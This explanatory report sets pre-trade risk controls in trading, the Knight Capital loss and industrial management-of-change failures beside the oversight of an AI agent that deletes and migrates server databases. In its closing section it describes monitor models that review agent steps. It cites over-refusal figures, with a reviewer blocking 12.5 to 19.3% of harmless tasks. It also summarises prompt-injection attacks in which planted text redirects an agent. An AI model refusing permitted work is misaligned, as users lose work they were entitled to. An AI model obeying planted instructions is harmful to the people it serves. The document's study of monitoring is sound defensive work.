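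According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary of the study, the sample contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days. That is about 1,700 a second over an eight-and-a-half-hour day. A single program that took half a millisecond to process each message could keep up with this average rate, though not with bursts. But a trader whose orders took half a millisecond longer than everyone else's would lose nearly every race, because the winner most often beat the first loser by only 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second).

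Aquilina and colleagues counted 537 races a day in the average share of the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. Races made up about 22% of the trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them. The average race was worth about £2. A firm therefore gains a little, many times a day, from every microsecond it cuts from its checks. A missing check rarely causes a loss, but the loss can be enormous. This is a fairly good argument for making the checks compulsory, so that no firm can win races by leaving them out.

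### The American and European rules

Some American brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity without any risk checks, a practice known as "naked" access. The SEC (2010), the American securities regulator, ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5. The SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

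The rule requires brokers to apply checks before an order enters the market. These must stop orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look mistaken because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The broker must keep control of the checks, with narrow exceptions, and review at least once a year whether they work. Its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

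The EU's version is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6. Article 15 prescribes five pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks on an order before it reaches the market. *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, in the handbook of the FCA, the British financial regulator, requires exchanges and other trading venues to add a second layer by running their own checks on price, value and volume.

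### One order through five controls

Suppose an algorithm wants to buy 2,000 shares at €50.20 each, and the last trade was at €50.00. With invented limits, the five controls might work like this:

| Control | What the program compares | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | €50.20 | €48.50 to €51.50, or 3% either side of the last trade | Pass |
| Maximum value | 2,000 × €50.20 = €100,400 | €250,000 | Pass |
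| Maximum volume | 2,000 shares | 10,000 shares | Pass |
| Message limit | 41st message this second | 100 a second | Pass |
| Throttle on repeated execution | 12th run of this strategy | 50 runs, after which a designated person has to switch it back on | Pass |

An extra zero in the quantity makes the order 20,000 shares worth €1,004,000, which fails the value and volume checks. An order with a misplaced decimal point in the price, €502 instead of €50.20, fails the collar and value checks. The volume limit is still useful for cheap shares. An order for 20,000 shares at €2 costs only €40,000, but it could exceed a small company's daily trading volume.

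The first three controls need only the order, the last price and fixed limits. The message limit and the throttle also need a counter, which lets them stop a program that repeats a harmless order too often.

Suppose the customer wanted to sell the 2,000 shares and the algorithm buys them by mistake. The order passes all five controls because nothing in it reveals the error. The customer ends up with 4,000 more shares than intended, worth about €200,000.

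### Hard and soft blocks

ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, distinguishes two kinds of block in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A hard block stops an order that exceeds a limit, and the trader cannot override it, even by changing the limit or splitting the order. A soft block has a lower threshold. It warns the trader and holds the order until the trader overrides the block. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones. The briefing follows a review that ESMA began after a mistaken Citigroup order caused a flash crash in Nordic shares in 2022.

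With a soft limit of €80,000, the order above would trigger a warning. ESMA recommends that the trader should have to take an active step to release the order, such as retyping its details. That takes several seconds, about a million times as long as the winning margin in a typical race. A soft block is a small per-plan review by a person, and it suits orders that aren't urgent.

A firm may occasionally want to send an order that a hard block has stopped. The European Commission allows this for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if the risk management department verifies the order and a designated person authorises it. ESMA states that a block the trading desk can lift by itself is not a hard block.

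### How fast the hardware is

The fastest firms run their checks on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. Separate circuits can check the price, value and volume at the same time, so twenty checks can take only slightly longer than one.

After the American rule came in, vendors and banks competed to advertise the shortest delay. The following claims are their own, reported in A-Team Insight's *FPGA Momentum Accelerates!* and in WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed to Provide Ultra-Fast Risk Checks to LSE* and *NanoSpeed Launches CME-Certified Ultra-Fast FPGA*. A nanosecond is a thousandth of a microsecond.

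| Firm | Claim |
|---|---|
| Fixnetix | More than 20 checks in under 100 nanoseconds; as little as 740 for the whole trip through its gateway |
| NanoSpeed, London orders | Under 500 nanoseconds |
| NanoSpeed, Chicago futures orders | Under 60 nanoseconds |
| Deutsche Bank | 1,350 or 1,750 nanoseconds, depending on the message format |
| Nomura | Under 1,800 or 2,800 nanoseconds for its trading platform, depending on the format |

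These figures don't all measure the same thing, and each comes from a vendor. Independent tests measure other parts of the process. In *CME tick-to-trade with Exegy Xero FPGA card* (2019), STAC, a company that runs benchmark tests for the finance industry, reported a maximum of 789 nanoseconds from the arrival of market data to the start of an order, with as little trading logic as possible. A newer STAC test (2024) found a minimum of 13.9 nanoseconds for getting data into a chip and an order out. That benchmark includes essentially no trading logic, as STAC (2020) explained for an earlier test, so any risk check would add to the 13.9 nanoseconds.

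*FinHardBench* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used chip layout software to calculate timings for a six-stage chain from receiving market data to matching an order, with a risk check as the fifth stage. The best configuration took 107.5 nanoseconds in total. The stage that keeps the list of open orders was the slowest and limited the speed of the others. A separate circuit for limiting the rate of orders had a delay of 3.9 nanoseconds between its relevant inputs and outputs. These are calculations for a fairly modest chip rather than measurements from live trading, but they make the vendors' claims of around 100 nanoseconds believable.

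A check of 100 nanoseconds takes 1% to 2% of the 5 to 10 microseconds by which the typical London race was won. Even Deutsche Bank's slower figure is only about a fifth to a third of that margin. The comparison may be too favourable now, because the London data are from 2015 and trading firms have become faster. Fu and colleagues say a difference of 5 to 10 nanoseconds gives a firm an advantage. But competitors have to run checks too, so a firm is at a disadvantage only if its own check is slower than theirs, and only by the difference.

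### Where the analysis happens

There is no time to analyse hazards in 100 nanoseconds, so people do the analysis at design time. They set limits days or months in advance, and the chip checks each order against them. ESMA expects the trading, risk management and compliance departments to set the limits together, with support from IT. Traders know the market and what the business needs, risk managers know how much the firm can afford to lose, and compliance staff know the law.

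ESMA expects firms to document how they calibrate the limits and to use quantitative data. They should consider at least the type of trading, the signals the algorithms react to, the instruments, the venues, their own risk tolerance, and current prices, liquidity and volatility. If machine learning or generative AI produces the signals, firms should also consider the risks of using it.

Even the price collar requires a choice between a fixed reference price and one that moves with the last trade, and both have drawbacks. If the firm sets the collar at 3% either side of yesterday's closing price of €50 and good news lifts the share to €53, the collar blocks every buy order near the new price. If the collar moves with the last trade, a runaway algorithm can push it upwards by buying at 3% above the previous price each time, and 24 such purchases could double the price without violating the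 collar. The European Commission therefore requires collars to work over a period of time as well as order by order.

Firms also have to test the controls. ESMA wants them to do this before first use, after any major change to the algorithm that contains the controls, and after an incident or market upheaval that might have made the controls ineffective. Firms should count how often each control is triggered and use the count when they revise the limits. RTS 6 also requires an annual stress test with twice the highest number of messages from the past six months, which should show whether a queue forms.

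Fu and colleagues had six language models write 594 circuits for trading tasks. Of these, 206 passed through the layout software but gave wrong results in simulation. Circuits for risk and compliance did better than most, with 72% working correctly, which the researchers attribute to familiar patterns such as comparing a number with a threshold. A 28% failure rate is still too high for risk checks, and an engineer who looked only at a circuit's timing report would have no reason to suspect an error.

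ESMA also considers it good practice, where feasible, to measure the effect of the firm's orders on the market during the trading session and update the limits accordingly. The measurement can take a second or a minute without delaying orders, because the chip keeps using the old limits until the new ones arrive. The server company could do something similar by listing all connections to its servers once a minute and running a fast check against the list. The list would be up to a minute old, and it would still not include the billing program on most days.

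Changing limits during the day introduces further errors. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a list of findings by the body that oversees American brokers, describes firms that raised credit limits without approval or without recording why, and firms with no procedure to ensure that temporary limits returned to their old values. It also describes limits that were unreasonable for the firm's business, which a latency measurement would not reveal, because checking an order against a maximum value of €1 billion takes no longer than checking it against €250,000.

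### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software error on 1 August 2012. The following account is based on the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the market. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

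In July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician forgot the eighth, and no second person checked. The new code reused a flag that had previously switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

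In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of others.

Knight had checks, but not where the error arose:

| Place | What Knight had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the router | Several checks for mistaken orders | The error arose later, inside the router |
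| In the router | A cap on prices more than 9.5% away from the market | The cap didn't apply to these 212 orders, which arrived before the opening |
| After the router | No adequate check | A comparison of the orders leaving with those that had entered |
| The account where the unwanted shares accumulated | A limit of $2 million | A link from the limit to an automatic stop |
| The risk managers' screen | A display of positions after each trade | Automatic alerts, the limits themselves, and accurate figures when trading was heavy |

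Even if the price cap had applied, it would not have stopped mistaken orders in a share whose market price had moved by less than 9.5% since the router received the customer's order. Limits on the value or volume of single orders would probably have failed too, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares. A throttle set at 1,000 repeated executions would have stopped the router within a second or so, because it caused about 1,500 trades a second on average. An automatic stop linked to the $2 million limit could have been just as quick, because Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average.

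The alternative was for people to notice the problem, and they had several chances. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. The technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on Power Peg on those too. Under RTS 6, a monitoring system has to raise an alert within five seconds. At its average rate, Knight would have acquired another $12 million of unwanted positions in those five seconds, before anyone had read the alert.

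The checks failed because of flaws in the design-time analysis, and latency played almost no part. Even a check that took a full millisecond would have saved Knight nearly all the money. When the rule came into force, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. According to the SEC, it didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. STPA's fourth question, whether a command can last too long, fits the command "send child orders" almost perfectly, although that is easy to see in hindsight.

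Knight had also had a warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't consider whether others could send mistaken orders too. In its first case under the rule, the SEC (2013) announced a penalty of $12 million, less than 3% of what the later error had cost.

### From orders to plans

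An agent's operator has time to check every plan, just as trading firms check every order, but it is difficult to know what the checks should compare. The server company has 17 seconds per plan even if it reviews plans one after another, and in that time a chip running at the speed Fixnetix claims could run its twenty checks 170 million times.

An order has few fields, such as the share, the quantity, the price and whether to buy or sell, and the exchange's rules define what each means. The harm it can do is mostly financial, so price times quantity roughly measures it. The instruction "Delete the orders database on A" has even fewer fields, but its harm depends on where the backup is and which programs still need the database. The database's size is a poor measure of that harm, because a tiny database might hold the passwords for everything else.

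Even in trading, the method works less well when the fields are less simple. FINRA found that some firms left certain order types out of their price controls, including pegged orders, whose price follows the market instead of being fixed. At Knight, each child order could look normal by itself, but it was wrong because its parent order was already complete, and no field of the child order contained that information.

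Pre-trade controls are also meant to do less than a hazard review. They block orders that are far outside the usual range but let many smaller mistakes through. About a fifth of the London races lost money within a second, and no regulator expects a check to prevent that. A firm that has bought the wrong shares can usually sell them at a loss, but a company that has deleted its only copy of a database can't recover it.

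A plan template can be made as simple as an order. If the agent may only fill in a server, a database and a backup location, a program can check those three fields very quickly. This works to the extent that somebody has worked out beforehand what each combination does, as exchanges have for their order types. It doesn't help with plans that the agent composes freely, and it helps even less with a step that runs a script.

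Some of the trading controls would carry over with almost no changes. The company could limit the agent to one deleted database per plan and 500 gigabytes of deleted data a day, and disable a template after 20 uses until a person has reviewed the results. These limits would take microseconds to check and could stop an agent that keeps repeating the same mistake, as Knight's router did. The migration plan would still pass, because it deletes only one database.

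## When a change makes a hazard analysis out of date

In 2003, an analyst could have shown that Knight Capital's Power Peg function would not trade too many shares. Knight moved the share counter in 2005, which would have made that analysis wrong.

The validity of a hazard analysis is the set of conditions under which its conclusions hold. For Power Peg, one condition was that the counter still signaled the function to stop. The server team's rule lets the agent delete a database only after backing it up on another machine. That rule is valid only if the company is not about to wipe the other machine, the program that compares the two copies reads every record, and nothing still depends on the old database.

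A hazard analysis stays valid for as long as the conditions it depends on hold, which may be twenty years or an afternoon. Suppose an analysis depends on 50 facts, and each has a 1% chance of changing in any month, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 still hold is 61% after one month and 5% after six. With only ten such facts, the chances are 90% and 55%. A team therefore gains a lot by writing rules that rely on few facts. It should also write those facts down, because people can't watch for changes in a condition if they don't know the analysis depends on it.

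### Changes and replacements in kind

Process plants deal with this problem through management of change, a procedure for reviewing each change for new hazards before it is made. The Joint Research Centre's *Management of Change* (2017), a set of criteria for people who inspect hazardous sites in the EU, defines a change as anything, permanent or temporary, "which may have some influence on safety conditions". This includes removing something, building work next door, and new knowledge about a substance, even if the plant itself stays the same.

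The criteria have two exceptions. Staff may replace a part with an identical one or adjust the controls within a preset range.

American law calls the first exception a replacement in kind. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a federal rule from the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, defines this as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. This is looser than the European version, which treats any part that isn't identical to the original as a change.

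The difference matters when the specification leaves something out. In the hexane plant, a valve closes automatically when the pump stops. If the specification gives the valve's size and pressure rating but not its closing time, a slower valve still meets it. Installing that valve counts as a replacement in kind, but the HAZOP team's conclusion about reverse flow may no longer be true.

Plants also skip the review when the replacement is plainly different. In *Common Failures in Management of Change*, Clarke (2019) draws on nearly 25 years of visiting industrial sites as an insurer's engineer. He has seen staff exchange one valve for another without a review and, in an extreme case, one type of pump for another. He adds that installing better pipe material to prevent corrosion is still a change.

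### A larger pump, step by step

Suppose the hexane plant wants to replace its pump, which moves 10 m³ an hour, with one that moves 15. Under the criteria of the Joint Research Centre, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Somebody recognises the new pump as a change. Any employee can start the procedure, and a senior manager answers for whether it happens.
2. An engineer describes the design, the reasons for it, the cost and how the crew will carry out the work, including any intermediate stages.
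3. A quick screening decides how deep the risk assessment has to go. For this pump, a team would probably reopen the HAZOP and apply "more" to the flow. It might find that the reactor can now overfill before the operators have time to respond to the level alarm.
4. Managers approve each stage, and more senior ones sign off certain types of change. If the engineer alters the design late, somebody evaluates it again.
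5. Staff update the drawings, the operating and maintenance instructions, the emergency plan and the site's risk assessment, and everyone affected gets training.
6. Before start-up, somebody checks that the crew installed what the team assessed, that it works as intended and that no further hazards have appeared. Only then does the plant get final authorisation to use the pump.

If the plant skipped the fifth step, its HAZOP report would still give the flow as 10 m³ an hour, and the next team to use the report would base its analysis on that outdated figure. All the other steps depend on the first. According to the criteria, failure to recognise a change that affects safety is a primary cause of many accidents.

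Temporary changes go through the same procedure as permanent ones because they can be just as dangerous. The Joint Research Centre wants each to have a precise time limit and a new approval for every extension. After a set number of extensions, the plant must either treat the change as permanent or reverse it, and someone must verify the reversal.

Clarke says that the usual limit for a temporary change is 30 days, and that a change which has lasted three months isn't temporary. His favourite example is a hose that staff say is only there for the moment, when it has been there for months. An agent's operator could easily make the same mistake by giving the agent an administrator password for a weekend and then not revoking it.

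A stricter procedure doesn't necessarily help. Clarke describes companies that required a HAZOP for every change and built up huge backlogs, after which small changes tended to happen without any review. If the plant manager has to sign a paper form, staff may avoid the procedure at weekends and on night shifts. He prefers to base the depth of the review on a points score for the hazards involved, and to allow quick approval in emergencies if the normal process follows, usually within 24 hours. But a procedure that is too easy to start attracts trivial requests, and he has seen sites with hundreds or even thousands of open changes, many of which nobody intended to carry out.

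All this comes from one engineer's experience rather than a count, and he may remember the bad sites best. But it fits the Take 5 trial, in which workers who had to fill in a card for every task did so without looking.

### Triggers by event and by date

Management of change starts when somebody proposes a change. OSHA's rule also requires reviews on a fixed schedule. At least every five years, a qualified team must update and revalidate the whole hazard analysis so that it matches the current process. The employer must also certify every year that the operating procedures are current and accurate.

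Event triggers prompt a review before a change takes effect, but only if people recognise the change. Date triggers cover the rest, though often years late. Suppose a plant makes 20 changes a year, its staff recognise 18 of them, and it revalidates its hazard analysis every five years. The other two changes each year go unexamined for two and a half years on average. The plant therefore has about five unexamined changes on average, and ten just before revalidation. Revalidating every year would reduce the average to one but take five times the effort.

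This calculation assumes that the revalidation team finds everything. Clarke's experience with operating procedures suggests it won't, because the people who review them at set intervals typically try to confirm that the procedures are still valid. He also rarely sees a proper hazard analysis when such a review leads to changes.

OSHA's list of changes that need a review covers chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but doesn't mention staff. The Joint Research Centre includes staff cuts, the retirement of key people, outsourcing and a new owner, and Clarke gives an example of why such changes matter. Before the explosion at Exxon's Longford plant, the company had moved its engineers to a head office about 200 km away, a change that no drawing of the plant would have shown. The investigators concluded that the lack of engineering oversight was a key contributor to the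 explosion.

The eCFR text, current to 13 August 2026, still contains the five-year interval and the duty to manage changes. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) parallel programme is less settled. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* says the agency expanded its rules in 2017, withdrew many of the additions in 2019 and reinstated many of them in 2024, with most of the new duties due to begin in May 2027. The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposes to cut back the 2024 version and bring the programme closer to OSHA's. The proposal's list of topics includes third-party audits, power loss and the retention of hot work permits, but not management of change. The comment period has closed, and the law firm Spencer Fane expects a final rule later this year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

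### The Anacortes fire

In November 1998, a storm caused a change that nobody had proposed at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2001 bulletin *Management of Change* describes what followed.

One unit of the refinery heated a tar-like oil and fed it into drums several storeys high, where it hardened into coke, a coal-like solid. Operators normally cooled a full drum with steam and then water before opening it. On 24 November the storm cut the electricity and steam when one drum was only about 7% full. Power returned after two hours and steam ten hours later, but by then tar had blocked the pipe that carried steam into the drum.

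Something similar had happened in 1996. That time the staff added water to the partly filled drum, and when they opened it, water, heavy oil and coke poured out. An internal team recommended a written procedure for partly filled drums, but the refinery never completed one.

The supervisor in 1998 knew about this. He told the night shift to add no water and let the drum stand. The next morning he and the operators looked for signs that it had cooled. The exposed part of the bottom flange felt cool, and sensors on the outside of the drum showed about 110 °C, compared with about 430 °C for a typical full drum. They decided it was safe to open after injecting some steam. They kept the number of people to a minimum and had the workers who removed the bolts wear breathing apparatus.

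Only the tar next to the wall had cooled. The core was still hot enough to break down the oil, and when the bottom of the drum came off, hot vapour escaped and caught fire. The fire killed the supervisor, an operator and four contractors, about 37 hours after the power failed. A heat calculation would have shown that the contents needed weeks to cool.

The refinery's normal procedure assumed that the drum was full and that steam was available, which nobody would think of stating. After the storm, neither was true. The staff then did a per-plan analysis that was careful in some respects, since they remembered the earlier accident and took precautions against toxic gas. But no engineer was at the meeting, and nobody there knew what the sensors could and couldn't measure.

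The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concludes that management of change has to cover unplanned deviations as well as planned changes. It advises writing down limits for every common task, so that operators know when they have left the analysed range. A limit such as "call an engineer before opening any drum that has not had its normal steam and water" would have been enough here. There was no emergency, and the drum could have waited. The board's view that a mixed team would have prevented the fire is a judgement in hindsight, but it is plausible because the missing step was a standard engineering calculation.

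An agent can leave its analysed range in the same way. If a database copy fails halfway and the agent writes a new plan to clean up, that plan starts from a half-copied database, which the team that wrote the plan templates may never have considered. The company could have the agent stop and ask whenever a template ends in an unexpected state.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing made the change to the 737 MAX deliberately. The aircraft had a new automatic function, MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. In the original design, MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only at high speed. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

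In October 2018 in Indonesia, and again in March 2019 in Ethiopia, false readings from a single sensor on an aircraft repeatedly set off MCAS. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the US aviation regulator (the FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in 2019 that Boeing had not updated the certification documents to reflect the changes to MCAS. It also found that MCAS was never evaluated as a complete function in those documents. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff had known about the larger movement, but key certification engineers said they had not.

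An FAA spokesman said in 2019 that the change had not triggered another safety assessment because it didn't affect flight at high cruising speed, which the agency considered the most critical phase. An analysis of the worst case should still hold after a change to milder cases, but only if the change doesn't make one of them the new worst case. High speed was the worst case when the function moved the tail by 0.6 degrees, but nobody could assume that it still was at 2.5 degrees, so the screeners were using a result of the old analysis to decide whether that analysis was still valid.

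The crashes had other causes too, and an updated assessment might not have prevented them. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of unintended MCAS activation left out the failed sensor and the alarms it would set off. If a new assessment had also left these out, the stronger version of MCAS could well have passed.

### Changes to an AI agent

For the server company, "the agent has changed" can mean at least five things, and they affect different parts of the design-time analysis:

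| Change | What still holds | What the team has to look at again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Answers about what each action does to the servers | Anything the team assumed about the agent's habits, such as that it asks when unsure |
| New tool, a forty-first action | Most answers about the other 40 actions taken singly | Four new questions and 81 new ordered pairs of actions |
| Wider permission, such as access to the finance department's servers | The list of actions | Every context in which an action is unsafe, for the new servers |
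| New instruction, such as "finish every migration the same day" | Rules that a separate program enforces | Hazards of timing and order, since the agent now has a reason to skip a slow comparison |
| New environment, such as the billing program | Answers that don't depend on who uses a server | Every answer about deleting, moving or shutting down |

A design-time analysis that treats the planner as unpredictable, as Pek and Althoff did with their malicious planner, needs almost no changes for a new model version, because deleting the only copy of a database does the same damage whichever model causes it. If the analysis relies on the model behaving well, it may have to be redone from the start.

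The stricter European definition of a replacement in kind suits language models better than OSHA's. Under it, a retrained model counts as a change, but the same model on a new computer does not. Under OSHA's definition, a new version could count as a replacement in kind if it passes the same tests as the old one, because it then satisfies the specification. But a valve's specification covers most of what the valve does, while a few hundred test cases cover very little of what a language model might do on a real server.

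The company's staff will know about a new tool, because one of them has to install it. They may not notice a new model if the supplier replaces it under the same name. They are even less likely to hear about the billing program, because the people in finance who installed it didn't know they were changing the conditions of someone else's hazard analysis. The Joint Research Centre wants every department concerned to help review a change, but someone first has to identify those departments.

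ESMA warns trading firms that a series of minor recalibrations can add up to a material, untested change in a model's output, and it repeats the warning where it discusses AI. Suppose the company lets staff reword the agent's instructions without a review if the new wording changes the agent's choice in no more than 2% of its test situations. After 15 such rewordings, up to 30% of the choices could differ from those of the agent that the team analysed. The company can prevent this by comparing each version with the one the team analysed instead of with the previous version. If each rewording changed a different 2% of the choices, a 5% limit would then trigger a review at the third rewording.

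EU trading rules require firms to test an algorithm again after every material change. ESMA interprets a material change as anything that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance, such as new decision rules, a new market, different alert thresholds, another data supplier or retraining a machine learning component. Firms must record and approve each material change with a time stamp. They must also assess and validate their algorithms every year, even if nothing has changed.

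The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models also combines the two kinds. Under its 2025 chapter on safety and security, a developer has to update its report on a model when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such reasons can include further training, access to new tools, a new way of using the model or a serious incident. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it has to finish the update before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it also has to send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. These duties apply to the model's developer and don't require anyone to check whether the server company's own analysis still holds.

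### Approvals expire too

An analysis of a single plan also depends on conditions, which tend to be more specific and so can stop holding within hours. OSHA's rule requires a permit for welding and similar work to name the object being worked on and the authorised dates. An approval for an agent's plan often has no such limits.

Suppose the reviewer approves the database migration at nine in the morning, after a query shows that only the website is connected to server A. The copying takes until three in the afternoon. If finance installs the billing program at noon, the reviewer's approval, though correct at nine, is based on a fact that is no longer true when the agent reaches step 9.

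The facts behind an approval can change before the agent carries out the plan, and the risk grows with the delay. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. If those facts change once every 100 hours on average, about 1% of plans will be affected when the delay is one hour, and 21% when it is a day. At 5,000 plans a day, even a one-hour delay would leave about 50 plans a day running under conditions the reviewer never saw. Most of these changes will be harmless, but someone has to check them to know which.

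The company could give every approval an expiry time, as a refinery does with its permits. It could also store a fingerprint of the relevant facts, a short code that changes whenever any of them does, and have the agent stop if the fingerprint has changed since approval when it comes to execute the plan. This catches changes that happen within minutes, but someone has to choose which facts to include. A fingerprint of every server would change so often that the agent would always stop, while one that covers only the disks and databases in the plan wouldn't change when finance connects its program.

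The plan can also change after approval. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's bulletin describes a second accident, at CONDEA Vista's detergent chemicals plant in Baltimore in October 1998. The plant had recently switched from adding aluminium chloride to adding aluminium powder, and a reactive sludge then blocked the bottom of a reactor. A chemist tested a sample of the sludge, and an engineer calculated how much heat adding water would release. They recommended adding eight parts water to one part sludge, as fast as possible. Staff added the water, the temperature seemed to settle, and the chemist and engineer went home.

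The day shift supervisor then suggested a short burst of steam to clear the blockage, and the process supervisor agreed by telephone. The night shift's written instruction was a single line to use steam, so the night shift injected it continuously. The reactor exploded within minutes, injuring four people and causing about $13 million in damage.

The original analysis was itself poor. The temperature sensor was in a pipe where the liquid stood still, so its steady reading meant little. But the two experts had at least considered water, though not steam. If the agent may adjust a plan after approval, for example by replacing a slow comparison of records with a quick one, the company should treat the adjusted plan as a new one.

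### How often an agent can change

Suppose the server team needs three weeks to redo its whole analysis. If the company changes the agent every eight weeks and deploys each change immediately, the analysis is valid for five weeks out of eight. If it changes the agent every three weeks or more often, the analysis is never valid. The company could delay each change until the team has finished, as management of change requires. But it could then make at most about 17 changes a year, and it can't delay changes that other people make.

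Redoing the whole analysis is seldom necessary. For each fact the analysis relies on, the company can compare how long the fact usually stays true with how long it takes to redo the part that depends on it. Suppose redoing each part takes three days. If the set of tools changes every 60 days, the part that depends on it is out of date 5% of the time. If the connections between programs and servers change every week, the part that depends on them is out of date 43% of the time. During each three-day gap, the agent would propose 15,000 plans unless the company suspended the affected templates.

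Design-time analysis is worthwhile for what actions do and how they combine, because that changes slowly. For facts that change weekly or daily, the team is better off writing a rule that specifies which fact to look up and leaving the lookup to the per-plan review. So even ignoring the effort of repeating the analysis, no single rate of change marks the point where it stops being worthwhile.

A company can also analyse some changes before it makes them. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, allows this for devices that use AI, through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

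The server company could do the same for new model versions. The team would decide in advance which tests a new version has to pass, how far its choices may differ from those of the version the team analysed, and which permissions it starts with. A version that met these terms could go into use the same day, and any other would go back to the team. The analysis would then be valid under more conditions, but only for changes that the company makes itself and can describe beforehand.

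## Errors of the people and models that review single plans

An approval can be wrong before anything on the servers has changed, because the reviewer overlooked a hazard in the plan. A reviewer can also wrongly stop a safe plan. The miss rate is the share of hazardous plans that a reviewer approves, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe plans that a reviewer flags.

People who have to act on the alarms care about a third figure, the share of alarms that are right. It depends on both error rates and on how common hazardous plans are. Suppose 10 of the agent's 5,000 plans a day are hazardous, and a reviewer catches 90% of them but also flags 3% of the safe ones:

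| | Hazardous plans | Safe plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 150 | 159 |
| Passed | 1 | 4,840 | 4,841 |
| Total | 10 | 4,990 | 5,000 |

Only 9 of the 159 daily alarms are correct, or just under 6%. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need more than 26 hours to review one day's alarms, and one hazardous plan a day would still go undetected.

If h is the share of hazardous plans, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

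share of alarms that are right = h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f]

With h this small, the share of alarms that are right depends far more on f than on m. A reviewer that caught all ten hazardous plans but still flagged 3% of the safe ones would be right in 6.3% of its alarms, hardly better than before. If it caught nine and flagged only 0.3% of the safe plans, the share would rise to 37.5%. For half of its alarms to be right, it could flag only nine safe plans a day, a false alarm rate of 0.18%.

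### How language-model reviewers work

Most language-model reviewers of agents examine one step at a time. Before the agent uses a tool, the reviewer gets the user's request, the earlier steps and their results, the proposed action and usually a list of the available tools. At step 10 of the migration, it could still detect from step 2 that the backup is on the disk the agent is about to release. But it may stop a plan halfway, which is itself a hazard while the website is read-only.

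Errors also add up over the steps of a plan. If a reviewer flags 3% of safe steps, independently of each other, then 26% of safe ten-step plans will have at least one flagged step.

Refusing a task stops all of it, even if only one step was bad. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIAD, a system whose reviewer can let an action proceed, refuse the task, or return the action with written objections for the agent to revise. The reviewer then checks the revised action, up to three checks in all. For the migration, it could ask for a backup on another machine instead of rejecting the plan.

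TRIAD trains a fairly small language model as its reviewer, using recorded agent runs and example reviews written by a larger model, GPT-5.4. The researchers tested the reviewer mostly against prompt injection, an attack in which somebody plants instructions in the text an agent reads. They paired 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacks, for 2,040 cases, and ran them with four agents. Adding the reviewer cut the average attack success rate from 74% to 10% and raised the share of cases in which the agent completed the original task from 28% to 69%.

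TRIAD raised more false alarms in a separate test with harmless tasks, where the agents refused 12.5% to 19.3% of the tasks, compared with 0% to 4% without a reviewer. It also added an average of 5.1 seconds to each step, with a maximum of 24 seconds. At that average, a ten-step plan would take about 51 seconds longer, so the server company would have to run about three reviews at once to keep up with one plan every 17 seconds.

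Repeated checks give a hazardous plan more chances to be approved, which these averages don't measure. If the agent's revisions never remove the hazard, and each check independently misses it 10% of the time, the plan has a 27% chance of passing one of the three checks. In practice, 93% of the actions sent back for revision needed only one more round, but this figure doesn't distinguish between fixing the hazard and only describing the action better.

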